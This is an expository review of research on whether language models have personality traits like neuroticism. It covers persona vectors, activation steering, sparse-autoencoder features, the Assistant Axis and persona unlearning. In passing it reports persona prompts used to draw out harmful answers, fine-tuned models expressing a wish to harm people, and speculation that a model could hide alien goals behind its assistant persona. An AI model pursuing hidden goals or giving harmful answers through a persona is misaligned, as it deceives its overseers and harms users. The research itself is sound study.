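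The paper's 2026 revision adds 525 controlled sessions that test the role-play explanation. Khadangi and colleagues counted how often answers touched on a set of recurring themes, including training, evaluation, constraint, shame and having to be useful to have worth. Asking every question in a fresh chat barely changed the total, so the models weren't simply building on their own earlier answers. Telling a model that its account was wrong did not measurably reduce the themes. Banning words about training cut them from 17.1% of answers to 1.1%, but paraphrases of the same ideas remained. The themes also appeared when a performance review replaced the therapy.

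From this they infer a "stable alignment conflict schema", a lasting pattern in how the models talk about training and constraint. In their view, the pattern appears as shame and fear in a warm conversation and as technical description in a neutral one.

But "therapy client" is itself a persona. Clients in books and online usually have painful pasts and describe them in emotional language, so a model that plays one well will do the same. In 100 of the new sessions, Khadangi and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed only the interviewer's manner, then gave the models a seven-item anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. The average score was 13.1 with a warm therapist and 0.04 with a neutral interviewer. The models recognised the questionnaire in every session, so recognition can't explain the difference. If we treat the warmth as part of the persona, removing it lowers the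 anxiety score almost to zero, so these scores give no reason to think that the models are anxious by default.

The themes of training and constraint did survive, so the objection has to change here. A model has learned facts about how developers train and test systems like it. The question that produced the most themes asked how the model relates to the people who evaluate or rely on it, which is hard to answer truthfully without mentioning evaluation. When Khadangi and colleagues had the models answer in the third person, without describing an inner life, shame disappeared from all 175 answers, while limits or constraints remained in 99%. A system with accurate knowledge of itself and no inner conflict would produce the same result. A performance review also asks about limitations, so it is not a very different setting.

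Khadangi and colleagues rate their schema as consistent with nine of their ten tests, more than they do for role-play or the build-up of earlier answers. But they counted several of the nine as support for stability even though those tests found no clear change and had margins of error that allowed effects in either direction. They rated none of the ten as inconsistent with role-play. The themes sometimes spread to recipes and factual questions, but only within conversations that had already established the story, so we don't know whether the pattern affects a model's behaviour elsewhere.

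They suggest giving the models other identities in future experiments, which would come closer to the persona deletions in the story simulations. Suppose a model plays a librarian who has never been trained or tested. If the librarian talks to the therapist only about noisy readers and a difficult sister, the earlier themes came from what the model knows about itself as an assistant. If the librarian also keeps returning to punishment, constant evaluation and having to be useful, the model would be adding those themes itself, because nothing about the character calls for them.

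## Looking for the trait inside the model

A model playing an anxious librarian and a model with an anxious tendency of its own could write exactly the same sentence. With open models, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can also examine the numbers the network computed while writing it. They have found patterns in these numbers associated with neuroticism, and can make a model write more or less anxiously by changing them. It is less clear whether these patterns reflect the model's own character or its knowledge of anxious people.

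### Finding a direction for neuroticism

For each token, every layer of the network computes a list of numbers called an activation. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers in each. Unlike the weights, activations depend on the text, so they change when the prompt describes an anxious person. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. The trait direction for anxiety is then an arrow from where the points lie when the model writes calm text to where they lie when it writes anxious text.

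To find the arrow, researchers write two opposite prompts, have the model answer the same questions under both, and average the activations over its answers. The direction is the difference between the averages:

*v* = *h̄*(high) − *h̄*(low).

Because the questions are the same, most of what comes from their topics cancels out. The difference may still contain things other than the trait, such as a habit of writing "I feel" more often. Researchers therefore add the arrow back while the model answers without a persona, which they call steering:

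*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

Here *h* is the model's ordinary activation and α sets the strength. If a positive α makes the answers more anxious and a negative α makes them calmer, the direction affects what the model writes rather than just correlating with it.

Suppose a model used only two numbers per token. Its average activation is (6, 5) with the anxious prompt, (2, 2) with the calm prompt and (3, 4) with no persona, so *v* is (4, 3). To find how far along the arrow the default lies, we subtract the calm average from it, which leaves (1, 2), and calculate

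*c* = (1 × 4 + 2 × 3) / (4² + 3²) = 10 / 25 = 0.4.

The default is 40% of the way from calm to anxious. Adding half of *v* moves it to (5, 5.5) and raises *c* to 0.9, so the model should write almost as anxiously as it does with the anxious prompt. The default also lies slightly off the line between the two averages, by (−0.6, 0.8). Steering along *v* doesn't change this offset, which in a real model might represent the topic or the grammar.

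Runjin Chen and colleagues called such arrows persona vectors in *Persona Vectors* (2025). In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng write that these vectors can be used to monitor changes in a model's character after release, correct those changes, and filter out training data that would cause them. *PERSONA* (2026) uses a vector for each end of each Big Five trait. Users scale a vector to change a trait's strength, add vectors to combine traits, and subtract one to suppress a trait.

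Combining traits is harder when their directions conflict. Suppose the directions for neuroticism and extraversion each have length 1 and point partly away from each other, so that adding one unit of either removes half a unit of the other. Adding one unit of neuroticism and λ units of extraversion then moves the activation by 1 − 0.5λ along the neuroticism direction and λ − 0.5 along the extraversion direction. A full unit of extraversion requires a λ of 1.5, which leaves only 0.25 units of neuroticism. Ma, Zhang and Weng prove a general version of this trade-off, assuming that trait scores change roughly linearly with small changes in activation. Their proof fixes the amount added of the first trait at one unit. Adding two units of each trait would give a full unit of both, but larger additions are more likely to make the text incoherent. A similar conflict may help explain why Serapio-García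 and colleagues got smaller shifts when a prompt set all five traits at once.

### Scoring a trait from activations

Ma, Zhang and Weng turn the position of the default into a trait score. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, rates the answers that the model gave under the high and low prompts. If the anxious answers in the two-number example average 70 out of 100 and the calm ones average 10, the score is

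*s* = *s*(low) + *c* × (*s*(high) − *s*(low)) = 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 34.

The judge never rates the default answers. They only supply the activations for calculating *c*.

Ma, Zhang and Weng compared this method with two questionnaires and with a judge's ratings of open answers, using ten sets of questions for each. The table shows the average neuroticism score out of 100 and its standard deviation across the ten sets.

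| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 50-item questionnaire | 45.0 ± 18.1 | 42.5 ± 10.4 |
| 120-item questionnaire | 38.5 ± 9.0 | 30.6 ± 8.9 |
| Rated open answers | 28.8 ± 2.9 | 12.1 ± 3.1 |
| Activations | 36.5 ± 0.8 | 32.1 ± 1.1 |

The activation scores are by far the steadiest, which addresses the main complaint about questionnaires. But a steady score can still be invalid, and some of the steadiness comes from the formula, which takes a weighted average of two ratings. For Qwen, the weight *c* is about 0.45. If the two ratings have independent errors of similar size, the error in the average is about 0.71 times the error in one rating (√(0.45² + 0.55²) ≈ 0.71), whatever the ratings measure.

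For Llama, the activation score seems too high. The judge rated Llama's open answers 12 for neuroticism, but the score from its activations was 32. The formula assumes that an activation 40% of the way to the anxious average produces text 40% of the way to the anxious rating. If the text stays calm until the activation is most of the way there, the formula will overstate how neurotic the default is. Users see the text, so for most purposes 12 is the better description.

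The score also depends on how extreme a character the model can play. Suppose that, in the two-number example, the same anxious prompt produced a more extreme performance, with an average activation of (10, 8). The default stays the same, but *c* falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The score would stay at 34 only if the judge rated the anxious answers 130, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100. A model could therefore get a lower default score just because it is better at acting anxious.

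As evidence of validity, Ma, Zhang and Weng report that a model's five activation scores correlate with its five scores from the other methods at 0.85 to 0.99. Each correlation uses only five points, and nearly every method rates these assistants as agreeable, conscientious and not very neurotic, so a high correlation may not be specific to that model. Based on the published averages, Qwen's activation scores correlate at 0.95 with ratings of its own open answers and at 0.98 with ratings of Llama's. The reported correlations therefore show that the method recovers the usual assistant profile, but not that it can tell one assistant from another.

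Ma, Zhang and Weng became more cautious about what the score means. In an earlier version of their paper, they contrasted performed personas with "intrinsic dispositions". In the published version, they refer to a "protocol-conditioned behavioral bias" and say the method is not evidence of a human-like personality. To show that the steadier score is also more valid, they would need to score many models on one trait and test whether the scores predict how those models behave.

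### Separating neuroticism from its vocabulary

An average difference mixes together everything that distinguishes anxious answers from calm ones. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the parts. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands:

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each *f* is how active that feature is. For any one token, nearly all the *f* values are zero. Ideally, one feature responds to anxiety and another to the word "feel".

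Zhang, Wang and Su looked for Big Five features in an open model from DeepSeek with 8 billion parameters. For each trait, they had another model write 500 pairs of sentences that began with the same situation and ended with opposite reactions. In a neuroticism pair, someone stuck in traffic on the way to an important meeting feels hopeless in one sentence and looks for practical solutions in the other. They chose a feature as a candidate if it was active in at least 80 more of the 500 sentences at one end of the trait than at the other. They then steered the model with each candidate at several strengths and kept those that changed its answers in the expected way.

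Three psychologists reviewed 723 of the candidate features and accepted 138, or 19%. A feature can track a trait closely without affecting what the model writes. One conscientiousness feature was active in 88% of the diligent sentences and 10% of the careless ones, but at every steering strength the model still said it would remain calm and focused.

Zhang, Wang and Su then tested whether the chosen features respond to meaning or to wording. They had the sentences rewritten with different vocabulary and grammar, and again counted how many more high-end sentences than low-end sentences activated each feature.

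| Trait | Gap, original sentences | Gap, reworded sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 132 | 95 |
| Conscientiousness | 316 | 329 |
| Extraversion | 319 | 298 |
| Agreeableness | 157 | 160 |
| Neuroticism | 274 | 151 |

All five gaps stayed above the threshold of 80, so Zhang, Wang and Su count every feature as robust. But the neuroticism gap shrank by 45%, the largest drop of the five. The neuroticism feature was active in 322 of the original anxious sentences and 252 of the reworded ones, while the number of calm sentences that activated it rose from 48 to 101. It often activated most strongly on the words "and" and "feel", and on words such as "overwhelmed" and "consumed". It probably responds partly to distress and partly to the usual ways of writing about it. The rewriting may also have softened some of the emotions, which would shrink the gap even for a feature that responded only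 to meaning.

Zhang, Wang and Su next tested steering on everyday problems in which the model chose what advice to give a user. They compared the chosen feature with Jiang and colleagues' generated portrait and with an average-difference vector. The trait score is the share of usable answers in which the model picked a high-neuroticism option. With no intervention, that share was 21%, and 96% of answers were usable.

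| Method | Score when raised | Score when lowered | Usable when raised | Usable when lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | 22% | 13% | 97% | 98% |
| Average difference | 93% | 13% | 14% | 28% |
| Single feature | 44% | 10% | 96% | 94% |

The persona prompt barely raised neuroticism, and Dai and colleagues had found a similarly weak effect when they gave the same kind of portrait to Llama 3.1 8B. The feature doubled the score and left the answers coherent, so the model could give more neurotic advice than the prompt brought out. Only 13% of all answers produced with the average-difference vector were both usable and neurotic, although the vector seems the most powerful if we ignore the unusable answers. In one of those, the model repeated "I feel like I'm stuck in this situation" more than twenty times. However, Zhang, Wang and Su tested the vector at only one strength, and a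 lower one might have worked better.

Steering with the same features also changed the model's accuracy on a test of social skills. Accuracy on questions about managing responsibilities was 66% with neuroticism lowered, 57% with no steering and 43% with neuroticism raised. Accuracy on creative skill rose from 48% to 63% to 72% across the same three conditions. Zhang, Wang and Su see trade-offs like those in human personality research, but the results are weaker than that comparison suggests. Accuracy on organisational skill was 82% with neuroticism lowered, but 55% both with no steering and with neuroticism raised. All the published scores for that skill are multiples of one eleventh, so the test probably had only 11 questions on it.

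A bigger problem is that, for four skills (regulating energy, controlling impulses, conversation and persuasion), the published scores with neuroticism raised match those with extraversion raised to four decimal places. The scores with each trait lowered match too. This could be a copying error. If the numbers are right, pushing the model toward either trait damaged these skills equally, so the damage can't be a sign of neuroticism. Until someone rechecks the figures, the advice test is the better evidence that the neuroticism feature affects behaviour.

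### Where the default assistant sits

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant as a whole rather than a single trait. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to ghost and leviathan. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five prompts. Lu and colleagues discarded the answers in which the model didn't play the role. They averaged the activations separately for full and partial role-play, so one role could give two averages. Each model ended up with between 377 and 463 averages.

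They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the points differ most, then the next most important direction at right angles to it, and so on. In all three models, the main direction had characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The default assistant was almost at the consultants' end, only 0.03 away on a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. On the next nine directions, it was much closer to the middle.

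Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis with the same subtraction that gives a persona vector:

*a* = *h̄*(default) − *h̄*(roles).

The axis measures how much the model is acting like its usual self compared with the average of the roles it played fully. A different list of roles would give a somewhat different axis. It isn't a neuroticism scale, but the model's default character does have a temperament. When the researchers repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, the assistant's end of the main direction included "calm", "methodical" and "conscientious", and the other end included "mercurial" and "bitter". "Calm" was among the traits most similar to Gemma's default, and "patient" was among those most similar to Llama's.

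Role-play moves a model along the axis, and steering can move it further. When prompted to be a debugger, Qwen still identified itself as Qwen, a language model. When Lu and colleagues steered it away from the assistant, it identified itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years' experience. Under stronger steering, it described praying to the god of the code.

Ordinary conversations also move the model. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their default when users wanted help with code or writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or concerned the nature of AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far that reply moved from the previous one. A model's position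 therefore depends mostly on what the user has just said. This is compatible with a stable default, just as Fleeson's subjects varied from hour to hour around a repeatable average. The drift is also a reason for caution about the therapy sessions of Khadangi and colleagues, because such conversations move a model away from its usual character.

Lu and colleagues could hold a model near its default with a method they call activation capping. If an activation's position along the axis, *a*·*h*, falls below a floor τ, they add just enough of the axis to bring it back:

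*h*′ = *h* + *a* × max(τ − *a*·*h*, 0),

where *a* now has a length of 1. Above the floor, nothing changes. They tested capping on prompts that use a persona to get harmful answers, and it cut the rate of such answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four standard tests. So the axis affects how the model behaves and not only how it talks about itself.

Part of the assistant seems to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B toward the assistant and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The steered models described themselves more often as therapists or consultants, and Gemma used fewer words like "anxious" and "impatient". This fits the persona selection model, the idea that post-training selects and refines one of the characters a base model has learned to write. When Lu and colleagues gave Gemma's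 base version the answers that the finished model had written for each role, the main directions in the two versions were nearly identical. This is weaker evidence, because both versions were processing the same text, and any good language model can distinguish a pirate's speech from a consultant's.

### Representing neuroticism and being neurotic

A novelist must know how anxious people think to write a convincing anxious character, but need not be anxious. Similarly, a language model needs some internal representation of neuroticism to continue a worried letter, summarise a novel with an anxious narrator or detect that a user is upset. So we should expect to find a neuroticism direction in any capable model, whether or not the model tends to be neurotic.

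Most of the evidence from activations concerns how a model represents a trait. A difference in activations between prompted anxious answers and prompted calm ones shows that the model distinguishes the two. Successful steering shows that this distinction affects the output and that the model can write neurotically when steered. Persona prompts already show that many models can write this way. Neither result shows that a model has a neurotic disposition, which is a tendency to write neurotically without steering or a prompt to do so.

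Steering neuroticism down might seem to show that some was there already, since it cut the share of neurotic advice from 21% to 10%. But Zhang, Wang and Su subtracted a fixed amount of the feature from every activation, including those where the feature was inactive. That could make a model calmer than it was without showing that the feature had any part in its original answers. To find out whether the default relies on the feature, a researcher should remove only what is present:

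*h*′ = *h* − *f* × *d*.

Removing the feature changes nothing in a reply where it is inactive, because *f* is 0. If removing it makes the advice calmer, the feature was contributing to the model's default behavior.

The following tests would help distinguish a model's representation of a trait from a disposition to express it. In these tests, the prompts contain no anxious persona, and the users write about neutral subjects in a neutral tone.

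| Test | Representation only | Disposition to be neurotic |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the feature while the model writes its own replies | Mostly inactive | Active across many topics |
| Remove the feature's contribution | Choices stay about the same | Choices become calmer |
| Assign an occupation but no trait | Activity depends on the occupation | Activity stays raised in most occupations |
| Set tasks that don't mention feelings | Activity doesn't predict choices | Activity predicts giving up early or excessive caution |

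The last test matters most, because a feature could be active in every reply and affect only tone. Comparing models is also difficult because each has its own activation space, so a value of 3 in one and 2 in another doesn't mean that the first is more neurotic. Researchers can instead remove the feature from each model and compare how much the models' choices change.

Most assistants seem disposed toward calm instead, so removing a neuroticism feature that is already inactive would reveal nothing about them. A researcher would have to find whatever keeps the feature inactive, remove that, and see whether the model becomes more anxious. The Assistant Axis is a reasonable place to start, since calm traits lie at its assistant end.

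Google's Gemma 3 27B may be an exception. It expresses increasing frustration over several turns of failing to solve an impossible puzzle, and has ended up begging for help. The prompt contains no persona and the task doesn't ask about feelings, so this reaction is closer to a disposition than any questionnaire score. But this is only one kind of situation. To count as neuroticism, the reaction should also appear after other setbacks, such as a rejected draft or a rude user.

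### Training a different default

Developers can change a model's default traits without using the prompt, for example by training an adapter, a small set of weights added to the original ones, which stay fixed. An adapter trained for high neuroticism makes Gemma express more frustration at the impossible puzzles, and one trained for low neuroticism makes it express less. Reversing the sign of every number in the first adapter has much the same effect as using the second. On Llama 3.1 8B, adapters trained to raise or lower each of the Big Five traits all change the intended trait more than the other four, but none leaves those four unchanged.

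Adapters need a control just as prompts do. An adapter trained to leave all five traits unchanged made Llama more likely to apologise when a user wrongly corrected it, almost as much as the high-agreeableness adapter did. Without that comparison, a researcher would have attributed most of the extra apologies to agreeableness.

A model's default trait is real even if training produced it. People's traits change over the years, but psychologists still count them as traits because they last long enough to predict behaviour. A model's default, however, belongs to a particular set of weights, so a profile measured before an update may not describe the model afterwards.

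Training can also remove a model's ability to play a character. In *LLM Persona Unlearning*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to make five personas hard to elicit: sycophantic, hallucinating, impolite, apathetic and evil. For each persona, they had a model answer the same questions in the unwanted way and in a desirable way, then calculated the average difference in activations between the two. They then adjusted the weights until prompts for the unwanted persona no longer pushed the activations in that direction, while keeping the rest of each activation similar to the desirable version.

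In Llama 3.1 8B, the forgetting score for the impolite persona rose from 3.7 to 100, meaning a judge found no trace of impoliteness in answers to new prompts that asked for it. The model's average score on four general tests fell from 68.7 to 63.8. Other personas were harder to remove. The forgetting score for sycophancy dropped from 99.5 to 75.5 when an attacking model rewrote the request up to five times, so some of the persona remained.

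Li and colleagues also show that a damaged model can appear to have lost a trait. One older method scored 73.7 for forgetting impoliteness, but only 19 of the model's 250 answers were coherent enough to judge.

Unlearning limits what a prompt can bring out, which is different from changing the default. Li and colleagues did not try to remove the model's knowledge of rude people, and they say it may still be able to describe one. They did not test a neurotic persona, but if the same method worked for neuroticism, the model might recognise an anxious user and explain what anxiety is like, yet stay calm when told to play an anxious character. That would be good evidence that knowing about a trait and expressing it depend on partly different things in the weights.

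Training that changes a model's default in one setting may not change it in others. A model trained to respond calmly to upset users might still express panic when its code keeps failing. By the psychologists' definition, the change would then be a learned response to one kind of situation and not yet a trait. Anyone who trains a calmer default should therefore test it on setbacks that the training never included, and check whether the internal neuroticism feature is less active there too. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) similarly argues for studying models from the inside because Anthropic increasingly needs to anticipate how its training will shape their alignment.

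## What researchers conclude from the same results

Suppose a model scores 4.6 out of 5 for neuroticism when its prompt describes an anxious person, and 1.9 when the prompt names no trait. Researchers who accept both scores can still conclude that the model has no personality, that it has a measurable one, or that neither score measures personality. Some of these disagreements are about what the model would do in further experiments, while others are only about what the word "trait" should mean.

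### Role-play without a performer

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) makes the best-known case against attributing a personality to the model itself. A language model continues a text in whatever way its training makes likely. Anxious answers are likely after a description of an anxious person, and calm ones are likely after a description of a helpful assistant. The same process produces both sets of answers, so neither reveals the model's own character. Shanahan and colleagues write that "it is role-play all the way down", so they don't think the threats chatbots make when provoked reveal that character either.

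"Role play with large language models" compares the model to an improviser rather than an actor who has studied a part, using the game of twenty questions as an example. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot told to do the same only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits those answers. An anxious character should behave similarly. Asked what keeps it awake, it might name a debt in one run and a sick parent in the next, because the prompt specified that it worries but not what it worries about.

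This account explains why a single sentence can move the score so far, and why the chatbots that Khadangi and colleagues cast as therapy clients seemed anxious with a warm therapist and calm with a neutral interviewer. It explains the 1.9 less well, because if no character is the model's own, the same calm one shouldn't keep returning whenever the prompt leaves the choice open. Shanahan and colleagues can answer that developers trained the model to play a friendly assistant, but that training would make one character more likely than the rest, which is much of what people mean by a default personality. Shanahan and colleagues limit their analysis to base models, while most persona experiments use post-trained ones. They also warn that fine-tuning may blur the line between a model and its characters.

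Beckmann and Butlin (2026) argue in *Where is the Mind?* that personas are more than passing products of role-play, because researchers can now find internal patterns that make a persona coherent and repeatable. They ask which entity, if any, has a mind: the model in general, the model as it runs in one conversation, or a persona. The same question arises for traits, because a trait is a lasting tendency and must belong to something that lasts. If traits belong to the persona, the persona can be anxious even if the model isn't.

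Some philosophers doubt that anything lasts even through one conversation, because only the transcript connects each step of the computation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also reuses internal results stored for every earlier token. But those results depend only on the text and the weights, so a fresh copy of the model given the same transcript would rebuild them. They may keep a character consistent within a conversation, but a tendency that appears in every conversation has to come from the weights or from instructions included in all of them.

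### Scores that behave like trait scores

Serapio-García and colleagues defend using trait language for models because personality measurements of some models "under specific prompting configurations are reliable and valid". They argue that psychologists infer neuroticism, which nobody observes directly, from people's answers when those answers are consistent with each other and predict other things, so the same language should apply to a model whose answers pass the same tests.

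To pass the tests, scores for the same trait on two questionnaires from different traditions had to agree, and agree clearly more than scores for different traits. Neuroticism scores also had to rise with scores for negative feeling and fall with scores for positive feeling, as they do in people. The instruction-tuned models matched this human pattern, and the larger ones matched it more closely. The comparison with social media posts guarded against the possibility that one questionnaire predicted another only because a model answers all questionnaires in the same way.

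This position best explains why a persona's effects are coherent. An anxious persona changes the tone of a post and answers about mood, as well as answers to items that repeat the prompt. The position is weakest at explaining experiments in which self-reports and choices diverged, such as when an agreeable persona raised self-reported agreeableness but left sycophancy almost unchanged.

A deeper problem is that the correlations compare a model's answers under different descriptions, so the variation comes from the descriptions. If a novelist's anxious characters all sleep badly and her calm ones all sleep well, anxiety and sleeplessness correlate strongly across her characters, but we can't infer from this how she sleeps.

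Serapio-García and colleagues partly accept this. They call the traits "synthetic" throughout, and the abstract of the journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, describes a style that "can mimic different human personality traits", which is a description Shanahan could accept. But elsewhere they write that the test responses capture "latent LLM personality levels", which sounds like a property of the model. Their data support this only if the latent level is that of the character the prompt sets up. That may be the level that matters to a company that deploys a chatbot with a fixed persona, since its users interact only with the character.

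### Doubt about the tests

Psychologists expect traits to be internal, stable over time and consistent across situations, to differ between individuals, to influence behaviour and to summarise it usefully. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) compared Big Five research on models with these six characteristics and concluded that "none are fully met". If the questionnaire doesn't measure neuroticism in a model, then a score of 4.6 doesn't show that the prompt controls its neuroticism, and a score of 1.9 doesn't show that it is calm.

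The strongest support for this position is Gupta and colleagues' finding that scores change when the answer options are reversed. The position applies least to results that involve no questionnaire. For example, an anxious persona changes how judges rate a dialogue, and a risk-averse one changes where an agent looks for food.

"Not fully met" also covers different kinds of findings. Zierahn and colleagues call the evidence on stability over time insufficient and the evidence on behaviour mixed, but neither finding shows that models lack the characteristic in question. People don't fully meet the criteria on the list either, as psychologists' long dispute over how consistently people behave across situations showed.

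Researchers who reviewed these studies found that most give models much the same profile: open, conscientious, agreeable and calm. They take this lack of individual differences as evidence against the trait interpretation. But models can share a real tendency, just as nearly all Labradors are friendly, which is useful to know when choosing a dog even if it doesn't help tell one Labrador from another. A better reason for doubt is that the shared profile is flattering, so models could produce it through a habit of giving answers that make them look good.

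Zierahn and colleagues don't rule out stable tendencies in models, but they object to measuring them with human items such as "I leave my belongings around". They suggest studying characteristics such as how strictly a model follows instructions or how well it adapts. On this view, the jump from 1.9 to 4.6 could itself be a sign of a strong, stable disposition to follow persona prompts.

### Trait, role and situation together

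Nagao and colleagues conclude that expressed traits "are shaped by the social conditions in which dialogue takes place". If we treat the trait prompt as the disposition and the role and speaking style as the situation, we can't interpret the scores of 4.6 and 1.9 without knowing what role the model was playing, and neither score is its "true" personality.

Conscientiousness provides the best evidence for interactionism. When role varied, the interaction between trait prompt and role explained 20% of the variance in conscientiousness ratings, more than the role (17%) or the trait prompt (13%) alone. Neuroticism provides the weakest evidence, because the trait prompt explained nearly all the variance. The other personas had similar profiles when they played a salesperson, but the anxious persona's profile remained distinct. Interactionism describes these dialogues well in general but does little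 to explain the 4.6.

Han, Kwon and Gratch use Whole Trait Theory, which defines a trait as the distribution of a person's momentary states, with a stable average and a spread that depends on goals and circumstances. They conclude that their agents' changes between settings were "coherent adjustments" rather than random.

Almost any change can look coherent afterwards. In a task about which artworks to save from a fire, agents labelled high in neuroticism reached agreement with their partner in 90% of runs, compared with 30% for those labelled low. In a refund dispute, the rates were 0% and 10%. One possible explanation is that anxious people give way to a partner and resist an opponent. In the published word counts, however, the agents labelled high used fewer negative words than those labelled low (2.5 against 4.3 in small talk), the reverse of what the prompts asked for, so the labels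 in that table may be swapped. If the labels on the agreement rates are swapped too, the calm agents agreed in 90% of the artwork runs, which would be just as easy to explain.

Han, Kwon and Gratch acknowledge that it is still unclear whether these changes are adaptive in the way human changes are. Interactionists could answer the objection by predicting, before an experiment, which settings should bring out a trait.

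### One character selected from many

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, agree that models simulate characters but give one character, the Assistant, special importance. They argue that a model learns to simulate many characters by predicting text, and that post-training then "elicits and refines a particular such Assistant persona". They conclude that to predict what a chatbot will do, we should ask what the Assistant would do.

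The persona selection model treats training examples as evidence about who the assistant is. Each answer that the model learns to give raises the probability of the characters who would have given it:

*P*(character | answers) ∝ *P*(character) × *P*(answers | character).

An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce both scores. Suppose a calm assistant and an anxious one start out equally likely, and that the calm one would give each training answer 80% of the time and the anxious one 20%. One answer makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of calm, and three make them 64 to 1, which corresponds to the score of 1.9. If the persona prompt's description is 1,000 times as likely to introduce an anxious character as a calm one, adding it changes the odds to about 16 to 1 in favour of anxious, which corresponds to the score of 4.6. Deleting the prompt restores the earlier odds because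 the weights haven't changed.

The idea is most useful for explaining traits that nobody trained for. Models trained to write insecure code also expressed a wish to harm people. A model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. Marks and colleagues explain that the training examples suggested a certain kind of character, and the models took on that character's other traits too. Emotional reactions also fit this explanation. Claude models express distress at repeated requests for harmful content, and Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly encourage this.

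More training on ordinary text may also shift a model's default traits. Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026), in *Experiences Build Characters*, continued the text-prediction training of Llama 3 8B on collections of documents from fields such as law, medicine and literature. The resulting versions had different Big Five profiles, although no prompt gave them a persona. But Llama 3 8B is a base model, and Serapio-García and colleagues found that base models answer questionnaires unreliably. Some of the differences may therefore come from how each version handles multiple-choice questions.

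A coin-flip experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that only the Assistant has preferences. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message, written as the user's turn, that promised a dice problem if a coin came up heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it came up tails. The message broke off just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many such messages, the base version typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences thus affected text written in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues describe possible explanations ranging from a neutral simulator in which only the characters have goals to a model that has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. They leave the question open.

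The idea is also hard to refute. Marks and colleagues count a chatbot's humanlike behavior as evidence of a simulated character. When Claude Haiku 4.5 told a user that 3 + 5 = 8 was incorrect and then that it was correct, they suggested that the model was trying to play a consistent character and failing. They may be right, but without an independent test of what the model is attempting, they can explain any failed prediction the same way.

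### "The prompt can change it, so it is not a trait"

One could argue that the score didn't reflect a trait, because a trait persists when circumstances change, and a sentence in the prompt raised the score from 1.9 to 4.6. Zierahn and colleagues use a version of this argument when they count models' readiness to adopt assigned personalities as evidence against consistency across situations. If the argument is sound, it should also apply to people.

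A calm actor playing an anxious clerk would also see his score rise from 1.9 to 4.6 without any change in his own temperament. We are confident about the actor's temperament because we can meet him offstage. We can't observe a model outside a role in the same way, because without the persona prompt it answers as the assistant, which is another role.

An actor also knows that he is acting, and Lu and colleagues found a partial parallel in Llama 3.3 70B. When they prompted it to be an engineer and asked whether it was a language model, it replied that it was both. When they steered its activations away from the assistant persona, it denied being a language model. Still, the first reply could occur just because the model has learned to state that it is a language model.

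How a model plays different characters would be better evidence of whether it has traits of its own. Marks and colleagues distinguish faithful actors, who set their own aims aside while performing, from unfaithful ones, such as an actor playing Hamlet who uses the role to argue for higher pay for actors. If one model's anxious characters were all slightly calmer than another's, the difference would reflect that model's default traits.

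Mood is a closer comparison in some ways. A calm person who has just had terrible news may also score 4.6, and we still call them calm because they recover. The model goes back to 1.9 when the researcher deletes the persona and starts a new conversation, but this isn't recovery, because the new conversation contains no trace of the old one. To test for recovery, a researcher could delete the persona, leave the anxious conversation in place, and see whether the next twenty replies become calmer. A person's mood also changes what they feel and do outside the questionnaire, whereas an anxious persona may not change much beyond the model's tone.

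Fleeson found that people also change with the situation. Prompting a model to be a salesperson is a fair equivalent of changing a person's situation, but telling it "you are anxious" isn't, because a party or a funeral doesn't come with instructions about which trait to show. The second prompt is more like telling an employee to act nervous. An employee who does so shows that they follow instructions.

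The argument fails as it stands, since it would deny traits to people as well. Li and colleagues write *E*(θ; *c*, *x*) for how strongly a model with weights θ expresses a persona on average, given system prompt *c* and question *x*. The jump from 1.9 to 4.6 shows that *E* depends on *c*, but not whether the model has a calm default. That depends on whether *E* stays low across many questions when *c* names no trait, and across prompts that change the role without mentioning anxiety.

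### Disagreements about the word and about the world

Shanahan and Serapio-García disagree mostly about words, since they would predict mostly the same results. Both would expect an anxious persona to produce anxious posts, and neither would expect the anxiety to continue in a new conversation without the persona. Shanahan calls this pattern a character, while Serapio-García calls it a synthetic trait. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) notes that the role-play framing lets us use human terms for models "with a degree of impunity".

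Other disagreements would survive any change of vocabulary. The researchers haven't made all of these predictions themselves, but their positions imply them.

| Experiment | One expectation | A rival expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Give several models many occupations and no trait | Role-play: the occupation sets the level of worry, and the calmest model changes from one to the next | Measurable traits: the same models are calmest in most occupations |
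| Repeat the experiment with a different kind of test | Interactionism: each model reacts to the same occupations in the same way as before | Measurement doubt: the pattern changes with the test |
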